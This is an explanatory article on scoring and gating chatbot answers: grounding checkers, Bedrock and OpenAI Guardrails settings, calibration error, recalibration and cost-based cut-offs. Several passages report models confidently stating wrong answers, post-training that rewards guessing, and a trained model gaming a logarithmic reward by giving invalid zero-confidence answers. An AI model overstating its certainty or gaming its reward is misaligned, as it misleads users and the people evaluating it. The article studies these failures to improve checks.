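A judge's verdicts depend on its prompt, and even a published prompt can contain mistakes. In one worked example in OpenAI's prompt, a shop gives a full refund on orders up to 30 days old and a half refund on orders 31 to 60 days old. The assistant refuses any refund on a shirt ordered in the last 60 days. The refusal scores 0 for accuracy but 1 for policy compliance, although the policy requires a refund. The sentence still fails because it needs all four points to pass, but a judge given such examples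 may judge policy compliance unreliably.

### Minimum, mean and product

A gate needs one number for the whole answer. As with token probabilities, the scorer can use the lowest claim score, the average or the product, and these can differ widely on longer answers.

| Claim scores | Minimum | Mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Twenty at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
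| Twenty at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Nineteen at 0.99, one at 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.17 |

If each of twenty claims has a 95 percent chance of being right, and the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. The answer still passes a cut-off of 0.95, whether its score is the minimum or the mean of the claim scores. For a 95 percent chance that the whole answer is right, each claim would need a probability of about 0.997.

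Claims in the same answer are rarely independent. If the assistant has used another airline's policy, the deadline and the payment time are probably both wrong. Suppose each of twenty claims has a 95 percent chance of being right. If they are either all right or all wrong, the chance that all are right is also 95 percent. This equals the minimum of the individual probabilities, and no pattern of dependence can raise it higher. When errors tend to cluster, the true figure lies between the product of the probabilities and their minimum, which here is between 36 and 95 percent.

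The product of the claim scores comes closest to what a user wants to know, the chance that nothing in the answer is wrong, but it is very sensitive to errors in those scores. If claims scored at 0.95 are right 99 percent of the time, the product for twenty of them is 0.36 when it should be 0.82. The product also falls as the number of claims grows. If every claim scores 0.99, a gate with a cut-off of 0.95 releases answers of up to five claims and withholds anything longer.

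Using the lowest claim score as the answer's score blocks an answer with one badly supported claim, even if all its other claims are well supported, but a single mistake by the checker can withhold a sound answer. If the checker scores 1 percent of supported claims below the cut-off, and its mistakes are independent, the gate withholds 18 percent of twenty-claim answers in which every claim is supported.

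Cloud APIM uses the mean of yes-or-no verdicts. In the Eiffel Tower example, the source supports two of three statements, so the answer scores 0.67 and fails a cut-off of 0.8. Adding three trivial statements that the source supports would raise the score to five out of six, or 0.83, and the answer would pass with the height still unsupported. A twenty-claim answer can pass the same cut-off with three unsupported claims. The mean is useful for comparing two assistants because it shows what share of an answer has support. The minimum is the safer choice for the airline's gate, where one wrong deadline can cost a passenger her refund.

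How the scorer splits the answer also affects the result. With yes-or-no verdicts, the airline's answer has a mean score of 0.67 when split into three claims, but 0.5 when split into two sentences. The minimum is 0 in both cases.

### Small dedicated checkers

Calling a large model to check every claim gets expensive, so some developers train small models for this one task. MiniCheck, which Tang, Laban and Durrett released in 2024, takes a document and a sentence and returns the probability that the document supports the sentence. Its best-known version has 770 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial assistant. Its training data includes synthetic examples in which a sentence combines several facts from different parts of a document, so that the model learns to check all of them together.

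Vectara, a company that sells document-search and question-answering systems, publishes a checker called the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM). It takes a source and a generated text and returns a score from 0 to 1, where a high score means the source supports the text. Vectara also uses HHEM to rank language models by how often they add unsupported material to summaries.

Neither checker needs access to the model that wrote the answer, so a developer can use either one with any assistant. But if a checker returns only one number for a whole summary, the developer can't tell whether 0.9 means that everything has fairly good support or that one sentence has none.

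### Scores for single tokens

Token-level detectors avoid splitting by scoring each token in the answer. *Token-Level Truth*, a 2025 article from the project behind vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, describes one such detector. It takes the source, question and answer together, labels each answer token as supported or hallucinated, and merges neighbouring hallucinated tokens into spans. Here, a high score indicates a likely hallucination, and the default cut-off is 0.8.

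An entailment model then checks each flagged span against the source. It marks the span as an error if the source contradicts it and as unverifiable if the source neither supports nor contradicts it, and it drops the flag if the source supports the span. vLLM (2025) justifies this stage by noting that token labels alone reached an F1 of only 59 percent on hallucinated tokens. The stage can remove false alarms, but it can't catch hallucinations that the token detector missed, because it checks only flagged spans.

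*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) applies token scores to reasoning. Its detector, TokenHD, takes only the question and the answer, so it doesn't produce a grounding score. It checks solutions to maths problems for faulty steps, and these problems usually have no source document.

To train TokenHD, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini solve each maths problem twice and asked four other models to mark the faulty fragments. They averaged repeated critiques from each model, then combined the four models' labels, giving more weight to models that agreed better with a small reference set. They then trained small models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to predict these labels. Faulty tokens are rare, so training gives them extra weight; otherwise the detector would tend to score everything as safe.

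TokenHD flags a token if its score exceeds 0.5. It works less well on answers unlike those in its training data. The 8-billion-parameter version was trained on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Its token-level F1 on one set of maths problems was 65 percent, but fell to 41 percent when Gemini 2.0 Flash had solved them. Adding programming examples to the training data greatly improved its results on code.

A gate still has to turn the token scores into a decision about the answer. Min and colleagues designed TokenHD to locate errors, and withholding every answer that has a flagged token could be far too strict. On that set of problems, the 8-billion-parameter detector flagged about 1.3 percent of the tokens in error-free solutions by GPT-4o-mini, which averages about five tokens in a 400-token solution. The false flags may be concentrated in a few solutions, so the developer has to measure the share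 of sound answers that the gate would withhold, which could be much smaller than this average suggests.

### Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to language models through Amazon Bedrock. It announced a grounding check for Bedrock in July 2024, according to BigDATAwire's *Amazon Expands Guardrails Feature for Bedrock* (2024). In the current design, described in AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the application supplies a source of up to 100,000 characters, a question of up to 1,000 and a response of up to 5,000. The check returns a grounding score and a relevance score, both of which are higher for safer responses.

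AWS illustrates the two scores with a source that gives London as the capital of the UK and Tokyo as the capital of Japan. If a user asks for the capital of Japan, "The capital of Japan is London" gets a low grounding score. "The capital of UK is London" gets a high grounding score but a low relevance score, because it answers a different question. If both cut-offs are set at 0.7, Bedrock blocks any response that scores lower on either measure. AWS calls every response blocked this way a hallucination, including a true, well-supported answer to the wrong question.

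Developers can set each cut-off anywhere from 0 to 0.99. Bedrock rejects 1 because it would block all content, which implies that no response scores 1. AWS's *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications* gives example settings of 0.85 for grounding and 0.5 for relevance, and advises that a financial application may need a high cut-off. AWS gives no error rate for any cut-off.

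Bedrock processes a response in chunks and counts the whole response as relevant if any one chunk is relevant. AWS does not state how it combines grounding scores across a response, so a developer can't tell from the documentation whether one invented sentence in a long answer will pull the score below the cut-off. Streaming weakens the check further because the user sees the text as the model writes it. AWS warns that an irrelevant response may reach the user in full before Bedrock marks it.

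Bedrock now offers the grounding check in two tiers, Classic and Standard. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) introduced tiers for other filters, and AWS has since extended them to grounding. On the Classic tier, any information that the source doesn't state lowers the grounding score, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. The Standard tier accepts such inferences and phrases, and its scores vary less between different wordings of the same answer.

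Suppose the source contains the airline's 14-day limit and the cancellation date of 3 March, and the assistant replies, "Sorry about your flight! You have until 17 March to claim." On the Classic tier, both the apology and the calculated date lower the score. The same reply may fail a cut-off on Classic but score well above it on Standard, so AWS tells developers who change tiers to retest their cut-offs on their own data. For conversational and reasoning uses on the Standard tier, it suggests starting at 0.7 for both scores. According to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, one reason to stay on Classic is having cut-offs that were tuned for it and have not yet been tested on Standard.

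The tier can also change by accident. Classic is the default, and an update to a gate's settings replaces the whole configuration. If a developer rewrites the refusal message and leaves the tier out of the update request, Bedrock returns the gate to Classic. The cut-off stays the same, but the scores now come from a stricter check.

### OpenAI's Guardrails library

OpenAI's check is part of Guardrails, a free software package that developers add to their own applications. OpenAI labels version 0.2.1 of the Python package a preview. According to OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection*, a judge model (GPT-4.1 mini by default) searches the developer's document collection for evidence about the response, then returns a yes-or-no flag and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence reaches the cut-off, the library's default is to block the response by raising an error in the program. Developers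 can turn this off and handle flagged responses themselves, according to OpenAI's *Tripwires*.

The confidence score is the judge's confidence that the text contains a hallucination, so raising the threshold blocks less. OpenAI suggests starting at 0.7, moving up towards 0.8 or 0.9 to avoid flagging borderline cases, and moving down towards 0.6 to catch subtler errors.

| | Amazon Bedrock | OpenAI Guardrails |
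|---|---|---|
| A high score means | safe | suspect |
| The gate blocks | below the cut-off | at or above the cut-off |
| Raising the cut-off | blocks more | blocks less |
| Suggested starting point | 0.7, for conversation or reasoning on the Standard tier | 0.7 |
| Effect of a 0.95 cut-off | releases only the best-supported responses | blocks only responses the judge is almost sure are hallucinated |

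Both companies suggest a cut-off of 0.7, but a developer who moves from Bedrock to OpenAI and raises it to 0.95 for safety makes the gate less strict. If the judge's confidence were a true probability, the gate could release text with a 94 percent chance of containing a hallucination. To allow at most a 5 percent chance, the cut-off would need to be about 0.05, far below the range that OpenAI discusses.

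In a version of the library's code on GitHub, the prompt instructs the judge to flag the text if any factual claim contradicts the documents or has no support in them, even if other claims are sound. This resembles the minimum rule, but the judge doesn't score each claim separately. It outputs a single confidence number for the whole text, which depends on its ability to assess its own certainty. By default, the judge also doesn't explain its verdict or list the suspect statements, which saves time and money.

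In that version, the judge receives the response and the documents it finds, but not the user's question. It can't test whether the response answers the question, and a short reply may contain no claim to check. For example, "30 days" is a claim only when read with the passenger's question about the refund deadline. The judge can check more when the assistant answers in full sentences.

The search also affects the score. OpenAI recommends concise, authoritative sources over large, noisy collections. In its benchmark, the default judge's AUROC fell from 0.91 with a 1-megabyte collection to 0.80 with a 105-megabyte one.

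A judge can also fail to return a usable verdict. The library expects a reply in JSON format. If the reply is malformed, the library returns "not flagged" with a confidence of 0.0 and an error message. Because this score measures suspicion, 0.0 is also what an answer would get if the judge had checked it and fully cleared it. The gate therefore releases the unchecked answer, and lowering the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.6 does not block it.

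Engineers call this failing open. In the airline's example, the gate released 735 of 1,000 answers, and 35 of those were wrong. If the judge's output were malformed for 2 percent of all answers, regardless of whether they were right, the gate would release about 740 answers, about 38 of them wrong. The released error rate would rise from 4.8 to 5.2 percent, above a 5 percent target. The increase would be larger if long or confusing answers were both more likely to break the judge's output and more likely to be wrong. If a developer logged only the confidence, these failures would appear in the log as excellent scores.

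OpenAI calls the result for malformed output a "safe default", and failing open does keep an assistant working when the checker breaks. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, when a check fails to run, for instance because of an invalid model name, the program also continues by default as if the check had found nothing. Developers can set `raise_guardrail_errors=True` to make such failures raise an error instead. OpenAI's documentation does not make clear whether that setting also covers malformed output, so a developer who wants unchecked answers withheld should test the gate with a deliberately malformed verdict before launch. She can also have the program send any answer whose result contains the error message to a member of staff.

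## Whether a score of 0.95 means being right 95 times in 100

Suppose "30 days" gets a score of 0.95, whether from token probabilities, a grounding checker or the model's own stated confidence. The airline can read the number as a probability only if about 95 of every 100 answers with that score are right. A scorer is calibrated if this holds for every score, so that answers scored 0.8 are right 80 percent of the time and answers scored 0.5 are right half the time. Testing calibration requires a large set of graded answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong and can't show whether its score was accurate.

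### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

The usual test starts by sorting graded answers into bins by score. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses ten bins, as earlier studies did, and plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence in a reliability diagram. A calibrated scorer's points lie on the diagonal, while points below it indicate overconfidence, because accuracy is lower than the score. Every model in that study was overconfident.

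Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and mean score, weighted by how many answers each bin holds:

ECE = Σ (n_k ÷ N) × |accuracy_k − mean score_k|

Here bin k holds n_k of the N answers. The table works through an invented set of 1,000 answers.

| Answers | Mean score | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
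| 500 | 0.97 | 430 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.055 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 200 | 0.55 | 110 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.835 | 750 | 0.75 | | 0.085 |

An ECE of 0.085 may look tolerable even when the answers users see are less reliable than their scores imply. If all 500 answers in the top group score above 0.95, a gate with that cut-off releases only those 500. Of these, 70 are wrong, which is an error rate of 14 percent, while the scores imply 3 percent. The 200 well-calibrated answers in the bottom group lower the ECE, but users never see them.

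The fewer answers a gate releases, the less their errors affect the expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose a gate releases only 50 of 1,000 answers, all scored 0.97, and 20 of them are wrong. If the scorer is perfectly calibrated on the other 950, the ECE is below 0.02 even though 40 percent of the released answers are wrong.

Ten equal bins are also too coarse for a cut-off of 0.95, which falls in the middle of the top bin. If that bin holds 100 answers scored 0.91, all right, and 100 scored 0.99, 90 of them right, its mean score and its accuracy are both 0.95. The diagram shows perfect calibration, but the gate releases only the answers scored 0.99, and 10 percent of those are wrong. To check a particular gate, a developer should put a bin edge at its cut-off.

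Some benchmarks instead report the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, giving large gaps more weight. For the answers in the table, it is 0.095. The RMS error is never smaller than the ECE when both are computed on the same bins.

### A calibrated score can be useless

A model that is right 80 percent of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same score. A gate with a cut-off of 0.95 would block all of the model's answers, and any cut-off below 0.8 would release them all.

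A poorly calibrated score can still separate right answers from wrong ones. If every right answer scores 0.60 and every wrong one 0.50, a cut-off of 0.55 blocks every wrong answer and lets every right one through.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows with two extreme cases that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. If a model's confidence is always 0 percent, its calibration error is zero when all its answers are wrong and 100 percent when they are all right.

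The Brier score depends on both calibration and ranking. It is the average of (q − a)², where q is the confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The model that always assigns a confidence of 0.8 gets 0.16. An equally accurate model that assigned 1 to its right answers and 0 to its wrong ones would get 0.

### Overconfidence before 2025

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that image classifiers had become more accurate but worse calibrated. A small network with a 1998 design gave probabilities close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network that sorted pictures into 100 categories had an expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, of 16.5 percent.

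Language models can be much better calibrated right after their initial training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after post-training, the stage in which a developer uses human ratings and other rewards to turn a text predictor into an assistant. The score was the probability the model gave to its chosen option on multiple-choice exam questions. GPT-4's ECE was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after.

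Initial training penalises a model whenever its token probabilities differ from how often each token follows, which is close to training it directly for calibration on multiple-choice letters. Reward-based post-training rewards the answer itself. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, a guess earns the same reward whether it is made with full confidence or with doubt. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarises work by Xie and colleagues (2026), who also link overconfidence to reward optimisation, and better calibration to training that imitates example answers.

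Another problem with stated confidence was that models mostly gave figures between 80 and 100 percent, usually in multiples of five, as Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*. A plausible reason, given in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), is that a stated confidence is more generated text, and the model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often they are right when they do.

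### Measurements on newer models

Reasoning models round their confidence scores less than ordinary chat models do. On one set of questions in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), 91.4 percent of the scores from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61.1 percent for reasoning models. Stated confidence also followed accuracy more closely in the five reasoning models, which included o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their average correlation was 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models. A high correlation helps with ranking answers, but it doesn't mean that stated confidence equals accuracy. If a model is right 60 percent of the time when it states 80 percent confidence and 75 percent of the time when it states 95, its confidence and accuracy are perfectly correlated, but it is overconfident at both levels.

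In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested models on 2,500 difficult academic questions. They prompted each model for its reasoning, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 percent, and used o3-mini to grade the answers. The eight models in their main results, including GPT-4o and o1, answered between 2.7 and 13.4 percent of the questions correctly. Their RMS calibration errors, which measure the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, were between 73 and 89 percent.

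These errors partly result from how the organisers chose the questions. They tried each candidate question on several leading models and generally kept it only if the models failed. For example, a perfectly calibrated model might give 100 answers a score of 0.8 and get 80 of them right. If the organisers kept only the 20 questions it missed, its scores would still be 0.8 but its accuracy would be zero. The filtering distorts later models' results less because they weren't used in it, although they probably tend to fail on the same questions.

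Some of the answer keys were also wrong, and a confident correct answer marked as an error counts as overconfidence. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrected 1,143 flawed items and tested eight models from late 2025 and early 2026 on the text-only questions before and after the corrections. The table gives the percentages it lists for seven of those models.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Calibration error, original | Accuracy, corrected | Calibration error, corrected |
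|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 | 40 | 47 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33 | 45 | 43 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30 | 55 | 39 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 | 56 | 36 | 46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 | 56 | 48 | 49 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30 | 66 | 38 | 57 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20 | 73 | 29 | 63 |

GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 percent on the questions where Zhai and colleagues had changed the problem or the answer key. The corrections may make the models look slightly better than they are, because the team used models' answers to help find and repair faulty items. Even so, the best model in the table has an error of 32 percent.

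On these two benchmarks, a model's accuracy is a poor guide to its calibration. The most accurate model on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard answers 54.8 percent of the questions correctly and has a calibration error of 39 percent. The next two answer 46.5 and 46.4 percent correctly, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51 percent. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 private questions, also found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Larger models and more reasoning effort generally improved calibration.

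Several models in *ConfidenceBench* were reasonably accurate but had worse Brier scores than a baseline that guesses at random and states its true chance of being right. This doesn't take much overconfidence. On questions with four options, the baseline states 0.25 and gets a Brier score of 0.19. A model that answers 75 percent of them correctly but always states 1.0 gets 0.25, which is worse. Two models scored better than the human tester, though only one person was tested.

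Overconfidence also appears on tasks that models mostly get right. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering by AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 percent confidence on average but was right about 82 percent of the time. It gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100 percent, so a gate that required a stated confidence of 0.95 would have released most of them. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. The samples are small, with 122 scored answers for Fable 5 with buried evidence. In a sample of that size, an accuracy of 82 percent has a margin of error of about 7 points, which is far less than the 16-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and its accuracy.

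Two strong models can differ just as much on the same material. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) had two frontier models estimate probabilities for facts in police reports of road crashes, and compared 2,465 of these judgements with human labels. One model had a calibration error of 0.0027 and passed a standard statistical test for calibration, while the other failed the test and overstated how common the facts were. The well-calibrated model used 79 distinct values and the other used 87, so a model can give coarse probabilities and still be well calibrated.

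The least encouraging result comes from *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, which gave six frontier models the task in its title. In five of them, stated confidence either was unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed greatly and consistently between models, so a score of 0.95 mostly reflected which model had produced it. No recalibration could have made those five models' scores useful for blocking wrong answers, though guessing an author's age is an unusual task and the result may not apply to questions about refund deadlines.

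Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. It also reports that Opus 5 hallucinates factual claims slightly more often than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, despite being more accurate overall. This can happen if the newer model attempts more questions.

### Correcting the score afterwards

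A developer who can't change the model can still correct its scores. She takes a set of graded answers, fits a function that converts each raw score into the accuracy observed among answers with similar scores, and applies it to every new score. Three such functions are common.

Temperature scaling has one parameter, T. In its simplest form for a single score s, it converts the score to log-odds, ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), divides by T, and converts the result back to a probability. A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. The calculation resembles the one for sampling temperature, described earlier, but it changes only the score, after the model has written its answer.

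Platt scaling adds a second parameter, b. It multiplies the input by a and adds b before converting the result to a probability, so it can also shift all the scores up or down. Isotonic regression assumes no formula and fits the non-decreasing step function that best matches the observed accuracies. This makes it flexible, but it tends to fit chance variation when there are few graded answers.

Applied to the 1,000 invented answers, with log-odds as the input to Platt scaling, the functions give these results.

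| Raw score | Observed accuracy | Temperature, T = 1.9 | Platt, a = 0.49, b = 0.12 | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| ECE | 0.085 before correction | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0 |

The perfect result for isotonic regression is somewhat misleading, because the table shows how each function performs on the same answers it was fitted to. There would be some error on new answers. Guo and colleagues used separate test data and found that temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 percent.

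After any of these corrections, a cut-off of 0.95 releases none of the 1,000 answers, because the highest corrected score is 0.86. To release the top group again, the developer has to lower the cut-off to about 0.86, and 14 percent of the released answers will still be wrong. Temperature scaling, and Platt scaling with a positive a, keep the scores in the same order, and isotonic regression changes the order only by creating ties, so none of them can separate the 70 wrong answers from the 430 right ones. The developer does learn that, with this scorer, they can't promise that 95 percent of the released answers will be right.

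The correction is also specific to the questions she fitted it on. Suppose those were all about refunds, and the assistant then starts answering questions about baggage, where only 70 percent of answers with a raw score of 0.97 are right. The corrected score is still 0.86. Such mismatches are likely, because *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that overconfidence varied between sets of questions and was pronounced, for example, on logical reasoning and on a test of recognising hallucinations. One temperature can't correct question sets that are overconfident to different degrees.

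### Training for calibrated confidence

Another approach is to change what post-training rewards. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called RLCR, in which the model writes an answer and a confidence q, and loses reward in proportion to its Brier score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reward as

R = a − (q − a)²

where a is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with q = 1 earns 1, a wrong answer with q = 1 loses 1, and a wrong answer with q = 0 earns nothing.

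If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². The derivative with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability, q = p. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

A logarithmic penalty also makes q = p the best policy, but it has no upper limit, and it can make an honest attempt at a hard question score worse than a deliberately wrong answer. With p = 0.3, an honest attempt scores 0.09 under the Brier version and about −0.31 under the logarithmic one. A deliberately wrong answer with q = 0 scores zero under both.

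Damani and colleagues trained models on a small artificial prediction task. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, so its expected calibration error (ECE) was a perfect 0.00 even though its accuracy was 0. The model trained with the Brier penalty was right 34.4 percent of the time, with an ECE of 0.02.

On HotpotQA, the question set used for training in one of the main experiments, RLCR produced an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 under the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, with almost no change in accuracy. Calibration also improved on question sets the model had not trained on, but the remaining error was much larger.

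In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), calibration training applied after the model had finished reasoning left most of its errors with low stated confidence. This helps a gate more than a lower ECE would, because it moves wrong answers below the cut-off. The paper's analysis of the model's activations suggests that the model already had information about its uncertainty and that training made it better at putting this into words.

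Training of this kind can stall if the model starts out stating 95 percent for almost everything, because it rarely tries 40 percent and so is rarely rewarded for it when 40 is right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes CalibSFT, a step before reward training that teaches the model to use a wider range of values, with targets drawn from the model's own sampled attempts. Across 16 benchmarks, and with several kinds of reward training, CalibSFT improved both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers.

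*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same Brier reward but uses confidence statements from the reasoning as well as the final answer. Its stated aim is to improve calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy", which allows for some loss of accuracy.

It is still uncertain whether these gains carry over to an airline's questions. The CalibSFT tests used open-weight models and standard academic benchmarks, where every answer has a known grade. Without known grades, a reward for accurate confidence is hard to compute. It is also uncertain how well training models to decline questions they can't answer carries over to new settings. Wen and colleagues cite one study that found this skill to be independent of the task and another that found it transferred poorly across domains and models.

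### Averages over topics, languages and difficulty

Even a model that passes all these tests may be calibrated only on average. Suppose the airline's assistant gives 1,000 answers a score of 0.95, and 950 of them are right. The reliability diagram shows a point exactly on the diagonal, and the ECE for the whole set is zero. But 800 of the answers are in English, of which 780 (97.5 percent) are right, and 200 are in Portuguese, of which 170 (85 percent) are right. An answer in Portuguese is therefore three times as likely to be wrong as the score implies, and an answer in English is half as likely.

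Mixing routine and hard questions can hide errors in the same way. If a scorer is too cautious on routine questions and too confident on hard ones, the two errors cancel out within each bin. The threshold then appears reliable until a disruption fills the queue with hard questions from passengers who have missed connections and hold tickets from two airlines.

The remedy is to measure calibration separately for each group that matters, which takes many graded answers. With 100 graded answers, an observed accuracy of 95 percent has a margin of error of about 4 points, barely enough to tell 95 percent from 90. An airline with ten topics and five languages has 50 combinations, so even this rough check would take 5,000 graded answers, all with scores near the cut-off.

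## What a 95 percent cut-off costs

A single cut-off of 95 percent is easy to write into a contract or policy, and an auditor can confirm the setting without grading any answers. The figure is also familiar, because researchers in many fields report 95 percent confidence intervals and call a result significant if chance would produce it less than one time in twenty. The statistician Ronald Fisher popularised that limit in 1925 because it was convenient, whereas an airline setting a cut-off has to weigh the harm of a wrong refund deadline against the nuisance of a refusal.

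None of the products described earlier recommends 0.95. AWS and OpenAI both suggest starting at 0.7, though their scales run in opposite directions. A contract that specifies only the number lets the supplier meet it by using a scoring method that gives higher scores. For example, length-normalised token probabilities reach 0.95 far more often than token probabilities simply multiplied together.

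### The cut-off that the costs imply

Let a right answer bring a benefit b, a wrong answer do harm h, and a withheld answer cost c, all in the same unit. If an answer has probability p of being right, releasing it is worth pb − (1 − p)h on average, and withholding it is worth −c. Releasing is better when pb − (1 − p)h > −c, which rearranges to

p > (h − c) ÷ (b + h)

This is Chow's rule with the costs written out, and it assumes that the score is a calibrated probability.

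With b = 1 and c = 0, the best cut-off is h ÷ (1 + h), which equals 0.95 when h is 19. An airline that picks 0.95 with these values of b and c is treating a wrong answer as 19 times as bad as a right answer is good. But refusals usually do some harm too. If c is 2 and h is still 19, the best cut-off falls to 17 ÷ 20, or 0.85. The table applies the rule to some invented cases.

| Question and what follows a refusal | b | h | c | Best cut-off |
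|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund deadline, refusal costs nothing | 1 | 19 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Refund deadline, passenger joins a phone queue | 1 | 19 | 2 | 0.85 |
| Refund deadline, an agent takes over at once | 1 | 19 | −0.6 | 0.98 |
| Lounge opening hours, passenger looks them up | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Whether a medicine is legal at the destination, refusal costs nothing | 1 | 99 | 0 | 0.99 |

The cost of a refusal is negative in the third row because the agent gives the passenger a right answer, worth 1, and uses staff time worth 0.4. One assistant may get all these questions in an hour, but no single cut-off suits them all.

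The rule applies to each answer separately. If a right answer earns one point and an error loses 19, a batch in which exactly 95 percent of the answers are right totals zero. The airline's gate released 700 right answers and 35 wrong ones, for a total of 700 − 35 × 19 = 35 points, hardly better than the zero from switching the assistant off. The 135 answers that scored 0.95 or 0.96 lowered the total, because 23 of them were wrong and together they came to 112 − 437 = −325 points. Withholding them as well would raise the total to 360 if refusals lost no points.

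### Stating the cut-off in the question

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, applies the same arithmetic to the tests developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviews grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess can raise a score on these tests but never lower it, so a developer who tunes a model for high scores also tunes it to guess.

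The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in each question's instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. This is the cost rule with b = 1 and c = 0. The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5, 9 for 0.9, and 19 for 0.95. (For 0.75 the preprint lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Some school and university entrance exams have long worked this way. The model needn't output a confidence score, since an examiner can check its behaviour by varying t and comparing how often it answers and how often it is right.

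OpenAI's web article, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA to show what accuracy alone leaves out. The last three rows below are calculated from its figures, with scores per 100 questions.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 54% | 76% |
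| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 19 | −472 | −1,401 |

o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than the cautious model, but even a small penalty for wrong answers, anything above about 0.04, puts the cautious model ahead. More than half of the cautious model's answers are wrong too, however, and with a penalty of 1 both models score worse than one that always declines to answer.

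The proposal has since appeared in *Nature*. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call a test "open rubric" if its instructions state how it scores errors and refusals. They report that GPT-5 overtakes o4-mini on accuracy once the instructions make clear that only right answers earn credit. GPT-5 had evidently refused some questions it could have answered correctly.

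Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple gate on four larger models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The system released the first answer if they agreed and declined to answer otherwise. The table shows results without the gate and then with it, when the instructions didn't mention scoring. Kalai and colleagues give accuracy and the score with a penalty of 1. The other percentages are calculated from those figures and may be off by a point because of rounding.

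| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Released error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 | 28 → 13 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 | 47 → 25 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 | 49 → 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 | 45 → 37 |

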